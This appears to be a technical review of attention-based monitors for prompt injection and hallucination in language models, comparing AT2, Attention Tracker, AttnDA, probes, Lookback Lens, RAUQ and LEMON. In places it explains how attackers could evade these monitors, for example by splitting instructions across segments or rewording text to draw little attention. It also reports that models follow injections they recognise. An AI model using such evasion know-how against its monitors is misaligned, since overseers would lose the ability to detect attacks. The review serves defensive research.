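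Mihaila prefers human judgements to ablations as a standard, partly because ablations produce unnatural text. But an explanation can agree with human judgements without being faithful to the model. If BERT classified a post as hate speech because of its punctuation, an ExpNet that matched human judgements perfectly would still highlight the insult. ExpNet was also trained only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, whereas a safety monitor needs to work when the model goes wrong. Fitting to ablations, as AT2 does, suits safety monitoring better.

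### Interactions and words the model did not choose

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights capture only the first-order effects of ablations. AT2 predicts the effect of removing two sentences by adding their scores, so it can't represent cases where the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present.

In the earlier example, an email gives the date of a meeting twice. Suppose the model states the right date with probability 0.9 if at least one mention remains and 0.1 if neither does. When random ablations remove each mention half of the time, the average probability is 0.9 with the first mention and 0.5 without it, so the best additive score for each mention is 0.4. This improves on leave-one-out, which gives both mentions a score of zero. The additive scores correctly predict that removing both mentions lowers the probability by 0.8, but they also predict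 that removing only one lowers it by 0.4, when it actually stays the same.

An attacker could exploit the opposite kind of interaction. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes attacks that split a malicious instruction into four segments. Two segments contain different parts of the instruction, and another contains an order to join them. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 if all four segments are present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing any one segment would then lower the probability by 0.8. But random ablations keep all four segments only one time in 16, so even the best additive fit to these ablations would give each segment a score of just 0.1, underestimating the effect of removing it by a factor of eight.

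The other limitation Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not only the one the model produces. In their example, a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. Suppose that removing a sentence about dogs would change these to 0.8 and 0.1. The sentence made "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely, but the model computes its attention weights before it samples a word. For a one-word answer, AT2 therefore gives the sentence the same score whether the model produces "cat" or "dog", so the score has the wrong sign for one of them. In longer answers, later words can attend to different text depending on the earlier ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

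This could sometimes help a monitor. Suppose an assistant comes close to obeying an instruction hidden in an email but happens to produce a normal summary. A high score for the instruction would explain the summary poorly, but it could be a useful warning about the next email.

### Rare and adversarial inputs

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tried AT2 as one component of a prompt-injection monitor, while *AttnTrace* tested it alone. In half of the *AttnTrace* tests, an attacker inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in a long text. In the others, the attacker added five documents with false information to a database, and the model answered questions using 50 documents retrieved from it. Each method then picked the five passages with the highest scores.

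| Attack and dataset | Average attention | AT2 | Linear model fitted to ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Instructions, NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Instructions, QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| False documents, Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| False documents, HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| False documents, MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

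*Share of the five selected passages that came from the attacker, for Llama-3.1-8B, from AttnTrace.*

AT2 was better than average attention at finding malicious instructions but worse at finding false documents, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found it more faithful than average attention on this model. Their tasks included three of the same datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The tests measure different things, because a passage can come from the attacker without having much effect on the answer. Still, an operator who chose AT2 for its faithfulness on ordinary questions would have picked the worse method for finding false documents.

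*AttnTrace* suggests that AT2 makes errors because attention spreads out when several passages support the same answer, and because the learned coefficients may not suit new tasks. The first reason also affects average attention, so it can't easily explain why AT2 did worse. Passage length may also have contributed, since AT2 adds up attention over all the tokens in a passage, while the version of average attention in these tests divided by the number of tokens. This made little difference for the long texts, which were split into passages of 100 words each, but retrieved documents can vary in length, and a sum favours longer ones.

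An average over many prompts can hide such failures. If a method has an LDS of 0.85 on 990 ordinary prompts and 0 on 10 attacks, its average is still 0.84. Rare attacks also have little effect on training. Ten attacks among 2,000 examples would contribute only 0.5% of the loss, so a head that mattered only during attacks would have little influence on the fit. AT2's training also removes tokens independently, so it would remove all of a 20-token instruction only about once in a million ablations. The coefficients are therefore fitted to ablations that almost always leave some of the instruction in place, but are used to predict the effect of removing all of it.

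Attackers can also look for inputs on which a method fails. *AttnTrace* tests such an attack on its own method, which averages the attention on the most attended tokens of each passage over random subsets of the context. The attack adjusted the wording of a malicious passage to produce a chosen answer while drawing as little attention as possible. It produced that answer in at least 94% of cases, but the method identified the malicious passage every time. This suggests that a text can't easily control an answer without drawing attention. AT2 may be easier to evade, because an attacker would only need to reduce attention from the heads with large coefficients, and the coefficients for some models are public.

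Running ablations on the suspicious prompt itself avoids relying on coefficients learned from other prompts, but takes more compute. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect for a prompt. Its mathematical guarantee for the approximation depends on an assumption about the model's stability. AT2 has no such guarantee for any single prompt. Before relying on AT2, an operator would need to compare it with real ablations on attacks and other unusual inputs, and check the worst results as well as the average.

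## Detecting prompt injection from shifts in attention

The prompt-injection monitor Attention Tracker also relies on selected heads, but it selects them by their response to known attacks rather than by how well they predict ablation results. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung and colleagues describe a distraction effect, in which certain heads shift attention from the user's instruction to outside text when that text contains its own instruction. The monitor measures this shift at the last token of the prompt, which most directly influences how the response begins. It uses the ratio form of the focus score described earlier, which divides attention to the user's instruction by total attention to that instruction and the outside text. The monitor flags a possible injection when the average score over the selected heads is low.

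### How Attention Tracker selects heads

Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave the model an instruction to say a particular word. They compared each head's attention to that instruction when the sentence was harmless and when it contained a simple competing command. They kept a head only if

$$\mu_{\text{harmless}}-k\,\sigma_{\text{harmless}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

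where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score in each group, and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head averages 0.80 on harmless sentences and 0.30 on attacks. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, the condition is 0.60 > 0.50, so the head stays. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 0.40 > 0.70, so the head goes. A head whose score rises under attack can never pass, however reliable the rise is.

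In Llama-3 8B, the rule keeps three of the 1,024 heads. On deepset, a public collection of short prompt injections, those three heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Raising $k$ to 5 left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

The heads were selected using only the synthetic sentences, yet across five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark. In one model, the heads that shifted most were much the same in all three collections. Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected heads generalize to new datasets and attacks. They also reported that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly.

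Hung and colleagues ran these tests under conditions close to those in which they had selected the heads. The deepset collection contains no user instructions, so they put the same artificial instruction before every text, again one to say a certain word. When they tried other instructions on a small Qwen model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979.

A more realistic test gave weaker results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested the monitor on Gemma-2-9B, which was acting as an email assistant that could call functions. At a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 87% of one set of attacks and 69% of another. ShieldGemma, a separate classifier that needs no access to the assistant's attention, had a high detection rate and no false positives.

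### From short prompts to tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee used AgentDojo to test the claim about new datasets. In this benchmark, an assistant uses tools for jobs such as banking and workplace chat, and the tools' outputs contain the injections. Kawasaki and Lee treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues, and corrected an error in the original code that had misaligned the boundaries between instruction and data.

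With heads selected on the synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where results ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2. The average was 0.72 on InjecAgent, which also involves tool use, and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, which contains emails to an assistant.

Kawasaki and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the length and structure of tool outputs. In Llama-3 8B, harmless deepset texts clearly had higher focus scores than attacks, but on AgentDojo the scores of the two groups largely overlapped. For example, if a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to a harmless sentence, the focus score is 0.8. An injection that moves 0.2 from the instruction to the sentence lowers the score to 0.4. But if a long bank statement already draws 0.3 and the instruction gets 0.2, the harmless score is 0.4, and an injection that moves only 0.02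 lowers it to 0.36. If the scores of harmless statements vary by more than 0.04, the score can hardly be used to tell which statements contain an attack.

Long inputs also weaken other defences. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that simple injections in documents of thousands of tokens often got past defences that had worked well on short prompts.

Differences in length may also have made attacks in LLMail-Inject look easier to detect than they are. The dataset contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee used a language model to create harmless emails by removing the injected text. The harmless versions are therefore usually shorter, and shorter data tends to get a higher focus score even in a model with random weights.

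### Weighting every head

Kawasaki and Lee's own monitor, AttnDA, gives each head a weight instead of either keeping or discarding it:

$$w_{lh}=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{(1-\varepsilon)\left(\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}+\sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}\right)+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight from becoming huge when a head's score barely varies. The monitor multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds the results, and a high total means a likely attack. For example, a head whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 under attack, with a variance of 0.01 in each group, has a weight of $-0.5/0.02=-25$, ignoring $\varepsilon$. A head with the same variance whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has a weight of $+5$, so it also contributes, while Attention Tracker would discard it.

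| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 | – |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

*Average AUROC on AgentDojo over five models, from Kawasaki and Lee. For Attention Tracker, the training data serve only to select heads.*

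Selecting heads on AgentDojo itself barely helped Attention Tracker, while AttnDA reached 0.94. This is probably because Attention Tracker's rule discards every head that attends more to the instruction, relative to the data, when the tool output contains an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, the only model for which Kawasaki and Lee report this, 41.7% of heads shifted this way. They accounted for 27.1% of the total squared weight on AgentDojo, but at most 3.6% on the other datasets, where ignoring them mattered little.

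Noise probably explains some of these heads, since random variation alone would make about half of all heads rise. When Kawasaki and Lee refitted the weights on random resamples of the training data, about a quarter of the heads had no stable sign. But noise can't explain the whole pattern, because AttnDA reached 0.88 on held-out AgentDojo cases with this model, while Attention Tracker reached only 0.44.

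The weights also help explain why AttnDA dropped to between 0.62 and 0.65 when it was trained on other data. Kawasaki and Lee found that weights from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with weights from the other collections, compared with 0.80 between weights from two resamples of AgentDojo. A monitor trained on emails or short prompts would therefore rely largely on the wrong heads when used on an agent that reads tool outputs.

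More flexible weighting made transfer to other datasets worse. Using Qwen2 and trained on AgentDojo, AttnDA scored 0.84 on InjecAgent and 0.86 on LLMail-Inject, while a version that also modelled correlations between heads scored only 0.41 and 0.51. Weighting does not always help, either. On deepset, with training data from the same collection, Attention Tracker scored 0.98 and AttnDA 0.92. When the attack signal is concentrated in a few heads, the others mostly add noise.

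*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that also learns how much weight to give each head. It uses attention from the first few tokens of the response, so it can raise an alarm only after the model has started to answer.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

All of these AUROC figures measure how well a monitor detects injections, not whether the model obeys them. Gupta and Tembey therefore divided attacks by outcome in a study of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model, all with the same layout of a labelled task followed by labelled external content. The original selection rule left 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

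A language model judged each response twice, with a further review of unclear or conflicting verdicts. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially carried out the injected instructions, so quoting them or warning about them did not count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, but for failed attacks the AUROC was only 0.691 and 0.636. The AUROC for all attacks is the average of the values for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. On Qwen, where 40% of attacks succeeded, it is $0.4\times0.949+0.6\times0.691=0.794$. If only 10% had succeeded, the same monitor would have had an AUROC of 0.717.

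Gupta and Tembey suggest that attention tracks whether an attack succeeds because a model must draw on the injected text to obey it. This is plausible, but a model must also draw on a harmless email to summarize it well, and many of the prompts asked for summaries. If the selected heads measured only how much the response depended on the external content, they should have had trouble distinguishing successful attacks from harmless documents. They may instead respond to conflicts between instructions, since Hung and colleagues' rule selects heads that react to a competing command.

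Gupta and Tembey did not test this by ablation, and they acknowledge that differences in wording, length or source could affect the scores. They also added some attacks to the collection because those attacks had succeeded. These make up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen but 234 of the 569 on Gemma, and any wording they share could make successful attacks easier to detect.

The results measure how well the monitor distinguishes each group of attacks from harmless prompts, but not how well it separates successful attacks from failed ones. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on six models and four tasks, including translation and summarisation. They computed the same attention ratio for every head and trained two linear classifiers on it, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether it would succeed. The injection classifier, like Attention Tracker, detected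 injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model, but its score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of only 0.707. The success classifier reached 0.953.

The two classifiers used mostly different heads. In Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection required about ten heads per task, most of which shifted attention away from the user's instruction. Predicting success required 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. Heads that shift attention towards the instruction can therefore be informative, as they were on AgentDojo, and a rule that keeps only heads that shift attention away from it loses information about success.

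Whether a detector should flag every attempted injection or only the successful ones depends on what the alarm is for. When Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a plain instruction to classify the sentiment of a text, 322 of 500 attacks failed. With their two most protective instructions, all 500 failed. Attention Tracker flagged every failed attack, so a system that blocked whatever it flagged would have refused many tasks that the model could have completed correctly. The same alarms are useful to an operator who wants to find out who is planting instructions in documents.

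A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it, so recognition alone does not predict whether the attack will succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a test of fifteen models on web pages with injected instructions. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when asked separately.

### How far the two October studies conflict

An AUROC of 0.57 seems hard to square with one of 0.949, but the two figures measure different things.

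| | Kawasaki and Lee, AgentDojo | Gupta and Tembey |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks counted | All injections | Successful and failed separately |
| Prompt layout | User task and tool output | Labelled task and external content |
| Typical data | Long, structured tool outputs | Single documents, such as tickets and notes |
| Models | Five, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Two, with 26 and 35 billion parameters |
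| Cases | 51 in total | 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model |
| Attention Tracker, all attacks | 0.57 | 0.79 and 0.71 |
| Attention Tracker, successful attacks | Not measured | 0.95 and 0.89 |

Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it, so the figures to compare with 0.57 are 0.79 and 0.71. This comparison removes about half of the apparent conflict. The remaining gap would shrink further if most of the AgentDojo attacks would have failed. It probably wouldn't disappear, because the AUROCs for detecting failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's study were 0.69 and 0.64.

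Chance could explain much of what is left. If half of the 51 AgentDojo cases were attacks and all 51 were used for testing, the AUROC of a monitor that guessed at random would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for a single model. Averaging over five models reduces this variation less than it might seem, because all five were tested on the same cases. Gemma 2's AUROC was 0.83 with heads from the synthetic sentences but 0.53 with heads from AgentDojo itself, which shows how unstable the results can be. By contrast, the 95% confidence intervals for all attacks in Gupta and Tembey's study extend no more than 0.02 either way.

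The small sample also limits what we can conclude from AttnDA's 0.94. Kawasaki and Lee's confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. But the interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases, not from the small number of training cases.

Layout and length are still the best explanation for the low AgentDojo result. Kawasaki and Lee found 0.97 on deepset with the same models and heads, so neither the age of the models nor the selection rule can explain the drop by itself. Gupta and Tembey marked the boundary between task and content more clearly than many real agents do, which may have made their prompts easier. The studies had no models in common, so differences between the models could also matter. Running the newer models on a large set of AgentDojo cases and recording which attacks succeed would help distinguish between these explanations.

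Attention Tracker detected failed attacks perfectly in Qin and colleagues' tests but much less well in Gupta and Tembey's, so how well it detects them depends heavily on the tasks and attacks tested.

### Attention compared with activation probes

Kawasaki and Lee also trained activation probes on the hidden state of the last token in each model's final layer. When the training and test cases came from the same collection, the probes did about as well as AttnDA overall. But when the training cases came from one collection and the test cases from another, the average AUROC over the 12 possible pairs was 0.58 for the probes, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA.

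Kawasaki and Lee suggest that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which a probe can mistake for signs of an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) supports this explanation with probes trained on 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.165 higher than tests on a dataset left out of training. Hidden states also made it easy to identify which dataset a prompt came from. A probe can use this information whenever some datasets contain mostly attacks and others mostly harmless text.

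Other probes have scored well above 0.58. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on much larger sets of AgentDojo runs, with about 25,000 decision points for one model. The probes predicted exposure, which is whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. Across eight models, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on test cases where the task type, attack and system prompt were all new. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks.

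Differences in the amount of training data and the choice of layer may explain the contrast with Kawasaki and Lee's probes. Dong and colleagues found that when a probe had few training cases, its performance on the training data rose quickly while its performance on new settings lagged behind, a sign that it was learning shortcuts. They also searched every layer, and the best was the second of 32 in one model and the 18th of 64 in another, while Kawasaki and Lee used only the last. Dong and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the test settings, which somewhat inflates their results. Even so, Kawasaki and Lee's comparison shows only that attention transfers better than final-layer probes when training data are scarce.

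A probe that works well across agent benchmarks can do worse on other prompts. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe like Dong and colleagues' on AgentDojo and tested it on their own prompts. Its AUROC across all attacks was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. Attention Tracker scored similarly, at 0.794 and 0.707. The monitors differed much more when Gupta and Tembey separated attacks by outcome.

| Monitor | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
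|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

*AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless prompts, from Gupta and Tembey.*

PIShield is a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. J-Lens searches the hidden states for attack-related concepts, and the role probe measures how far the model represents external text as if it were a system message. Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks in both models, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey explain that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to refuse, which would make the signs of recognition strongest in attacks that fail.

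An operator who wants to catch both kinds of attack could run Attention Tracker and PIShield together. Both scores are available before the response starts, although current software needs much more memory to collect attention weights than hidden states. The combined monitor would need its own test, because raising an alarm whenever either score is high produces the false alarms of both.

None of the monitors in the table were trained on outcome labels, so the table doesn't show which source of information better predicts success. Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891 on Qwen3-8B when trained to predict success instead of exposure. Qin and colleagues' attention classifier averaged 0.953 for success, but on simpler tasks and different attacks. A fair comparison would require training both on the same attacks and outcome labels, then testing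 them on a kind of task neither had seen.

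## Detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks from attention

Prompt-injection monitors compare attention to the user's instruction with attention to outside text. The best-known hallucination monitor similarly compares attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own answer. It is based on the idea that when a model invents a detail, it is probably relying more on what it has just written than on the source text in the prompt.

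### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this idea into a score for each attention head. For a prompt of $N$ tokens and an answer that has reached token $t$, the lookback ratio is

$$LR_t=\frac{A_t(\text{context})}{A_t(\text{context})+A_t(\text{new})}$$

where $A_t(\text{context})$ is the head's average attention to a prompt token and $A_t(\text{new})$ is its average attention to one of the $t-1$ tokens generated so far. Because these are averages per token, the ratio depends on length. If a head splits its attention evenly between a prompt of 1,000 tokens and the answer so far, the ratio is 0.01 after 10 generated tokens and 0.09 after 100.

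The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the results to a logistic regression, which learns one weight per head. To get training data, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages, and its labels agreed with human judgements on 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

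| Training task → test task | Lookback, marked passages | Hidden states, marked passages | Lookback, 8-token windows | Hidden states, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

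*AUROC on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from Chuang and colleagues. The hidden states come from layer 28.*

With marked passages, the detector is given the start and end of each supported or unsupported passage, which a runtime monitor doesn't have. With fixed windows, which are more realistic, the lookback detector's score fell from about 0.86 on the task it was trained on to 0.66 on the other task, though the activation probe's score fell further. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a single model released in 2023, but later work found the same weakness on new data.

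### Other signals in the attention map

Later detectors look at more than the split between prompt and answer. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each head's attention weights as a network of links between tokens. They suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information, which mathematicians often study through the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian. In general, eigenvalues are expensive to compute. But tokens in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so here each eigenvalue is just

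$$\lambda_i=d_i-a_{ii}$$

where $d_i$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and $a_{ii}$ is the attention it gives itself. The detector takes the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them and feeds them to a logistic regression. On three models with up to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, with the best result on trivia questions. Each test used the same model and dataset as the training.

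Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how closely an answer is tied to its prompt. They define the distance between two tokens as $1-a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention between them, and find the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. If the first answer token gives 0.7 of its attention to a word in the prompt, and the second gives 0.9 to the first, the links have lengths of 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. A large total per answer token suggests a hallucination. The method averages this figure over at most ten attention heads, chosen with a small set of labelled examples. On Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.96 for questions about short passages but only 0.60 for news summaries.

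RAUQ uses attention to the preceding token to detect hallucinations, and it needs no labelled examples. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* that this attention drops in certain heads when a model gets a fact wrong. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it said a falcon, but he is holding gloves and a dagger. One head attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its attention was much weaker.

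In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the most attention to preceding tokens and computes a confidence $c$ for each token $y_i$ in the answer:

$$c(y_i)=\alpha\,P(y_i)+(1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c(y_{i-1})$$

Here $P(y_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to the token, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. If a token has a probability of 0.8 and the previous token's confidence was 0.9, an attention weight of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.81, while a weight of 0.2 gives 0.30. RAUQ then averages the negative logarithms of these confidence values over the answer and takes the highest result from the middle layers.

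Across four base models, RAUQ had a mean AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, a standard measure that uses only token probabilities. An ablation suggests that attention plays a bigger role than this difference implies. Dropping the attention weight from the formula reduced the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.413 to 0.330, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. But without attention, the formula becomes a running average that gives 80% of the weight to earlier tokens, rather than perplexity, and this smoothing may account for part of the drop. For models trained to follow instructions, which most operators use, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gave attention much less influence.

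Unlike Lookback Lens, RAUQ has no trained weights that could fail on new data. On the same scale, Lookback Lens scored 0.495 when its training included the dataset used for testing, but only 0.166 when it was trained on the other datasets. RAUQ scored 0.432 without any training. However, most of the errors RAUQ rated as confident were common misconceptions, which a model can repeat as fluently as facts.

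### Attention sinks as a common factor

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argued in April that several of these detectors respond to attention sinks. They define a token's sink score in a given head as

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1}a_{ui}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens numbered from 0. This is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and everything after it. Their own detector, SinkProbe, keeps only the few largest sink scores from each head, without recording which tokens they belong to. On four models and seven datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. It beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations, usually by about 1%. As with the spectral detector, the training and test data came from the same model and dataset.

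The spectral detector is the most closely connected to sinks, because its $d_i$ is the sink score itself. But the first token can attend only to itself, so its $a_{ii}$ is always 1 and its eigenvalue can't rise above zero, however much attention it receives. The largest eigenvalues therefore probably belong mostly to other tokens. The detector responds to sinks, but much less to the start token, which is usually the largest sink.

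In the detector of Bazarova and colleagues, a sink in the prompt shortens the distance between answer tokens and the prompt. If an answer token gives 0.9 of its attention to the start token, its distance to the prompt is at most 0.1, so the token appears firmly based on the source. The uniformity measure van Dijk used, described earlier, must also respond to sinks, because it is highest when a head puts all its attention on one token.

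The lookback ratio has no exact mathematical relation to sink scores, but sinks can still distort it. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer so far has 100. One head gives 0.9 of its attention to the sentence in the prompt that answers the question, while another gives 0.9 to the start token. Both give the remaining 0.1 to the answer so far. The two heads have the same lookback ratio, 0.47, although only the first attends to the source.

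The results on individual datasets also cast doubt on whether the lookback ratio measures grounding. In tests by Binkowski and colleagues, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 on trivia questions, which the models answered from memory, and 0.82 to 0.84 on school maths problems. Neither task included a source document, so the ratio could only compare attention to the question with attention to the answer. A high lookback ratio can therefore be a sign that an answer is correct, but it is not evidence that the model based the answer on a document.

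It is less clear why sinks predict hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from combining information across the input to relying on its general expectations. In two datasets, the layers that mattered most to SinkProbe were often those in which the size of the attention output differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. This did not hold in every layer, and the researchers say that testing whether sinks play a causal role would require experiments that change them. A simpler check on the lookback ratio would be to recompute it without the largest sinks and see whether the AUROC drops.

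### A monitor that ignores the order of heads

Lookback Lens, the spectral detector and SinkProbe all learn weights for numbered heads, but the same number can refer to a different kind of head in another model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva et al., 2026) gives an example in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B described a restaurant from the same business record. The restaurant closed on Mondays, but both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so their lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" could be compared head by head, and the correlation was 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that appeared in both models' answers, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

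This is unsurprising, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the parts of the output matrix that process their results, doesn't change what the model computes. To get around this, Chuang and colleagues had run Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on the same examples and fitted a regression that translated one model's lookback ratios into the other's. With this translation, a detector trained on the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.806 on the larger one, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the larger model itself.

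LEMON needs no translation because it ignores the order of heads. It is a small neural network that works on a graph of the text. The graph has one node for the prompt and one for each eight-token window of the answer, with links wherever attention exceeds 0.1. Each window also carries the average probability the model gave its tokens. In the version that did best on hallucinations, LEMON applies the same learned function to each head's values separately. It then averages the results over all heads and layers and converts the average into a risk score, so swapping two heads does not change the score.

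Averaging attention across heads also ignores their order, but it loses the differences between them. Two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5, the same as two heads with weights of 0.5. Squaring each weight before averaging distinguishes the two pairs, giving 0.41 and 0.25. LEMON learns a much more flexible function than squaring, so the pattern of a head's attention can determine how much that head contributes, wherever it is in the model.

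### Results on unseen models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five language models and tested it on a sixth, rotating until they had tested it on all six. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from passages and describing businesses from structured records. LEMON had a mean AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities and 0.515 for Lookback Lens. Matching the attention heads of different models by their average lookback ratios raised Lookback Lens's mean AUROC to 0.571.

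An activation probe scored only 0.514, but this is weak evidence about probes in general, because hidden states from different models have no common coordinates and the researchers only padded them to the same length. Untranslated lookback ratios have the same problem. Token probabilities mean the same thing in every model, so they are the more demanding comparison.

The six LEMON monitors also worked on ten other models, which answered general-knowledge questions without source text. The monitors' mean AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities, although token probabilities did better on Phi-4-mini. No dataset had more than 100 test answers per model.

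An AUROC of 0.694 is well below the 0.76 to 0.90 that SinkProbe reached when trained and tested on data from the same model, though SinkProbe scored whole answers to different questions. The window results for Llama-2-7B allow a fairer comparison because both detectors scored eight-token windows. LEMON had an AUROC of 0.749 with no labels from that model, while Lookback Lens reached 0.85 to 0.87 with training on the same model and task. Using a monitor trained on other models would therefore probably reduce accuracy, but by how much is uncertain because the datasets differed.

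LEMON's advantage is greatest when there are no labelled examples from the new model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also adapted LEMON to each test model by fitting a simple classifier to LEMON's internal features. With ten labelled examples, the adapted version beat a lookback classifier trained on the same examples by 0.022 AUROC. With more examples, they performed about equally well. LEMON is therefore most useful just after a model's release. An operator who can label the new model's answers may do as well with the simpler lookback classifier.

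### How much attention adds

LEMON uses token probabilities as well as attention, so it could outperform raw probabilities because of its training rather than because it uses attention. To separate these effects, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained one version on probabilities alone and another on attention alone.

| Test model | Raw probabilities | Trained, probabilities only | Trained, attention only | LEMON |
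|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.647 | 0.702 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.685 |
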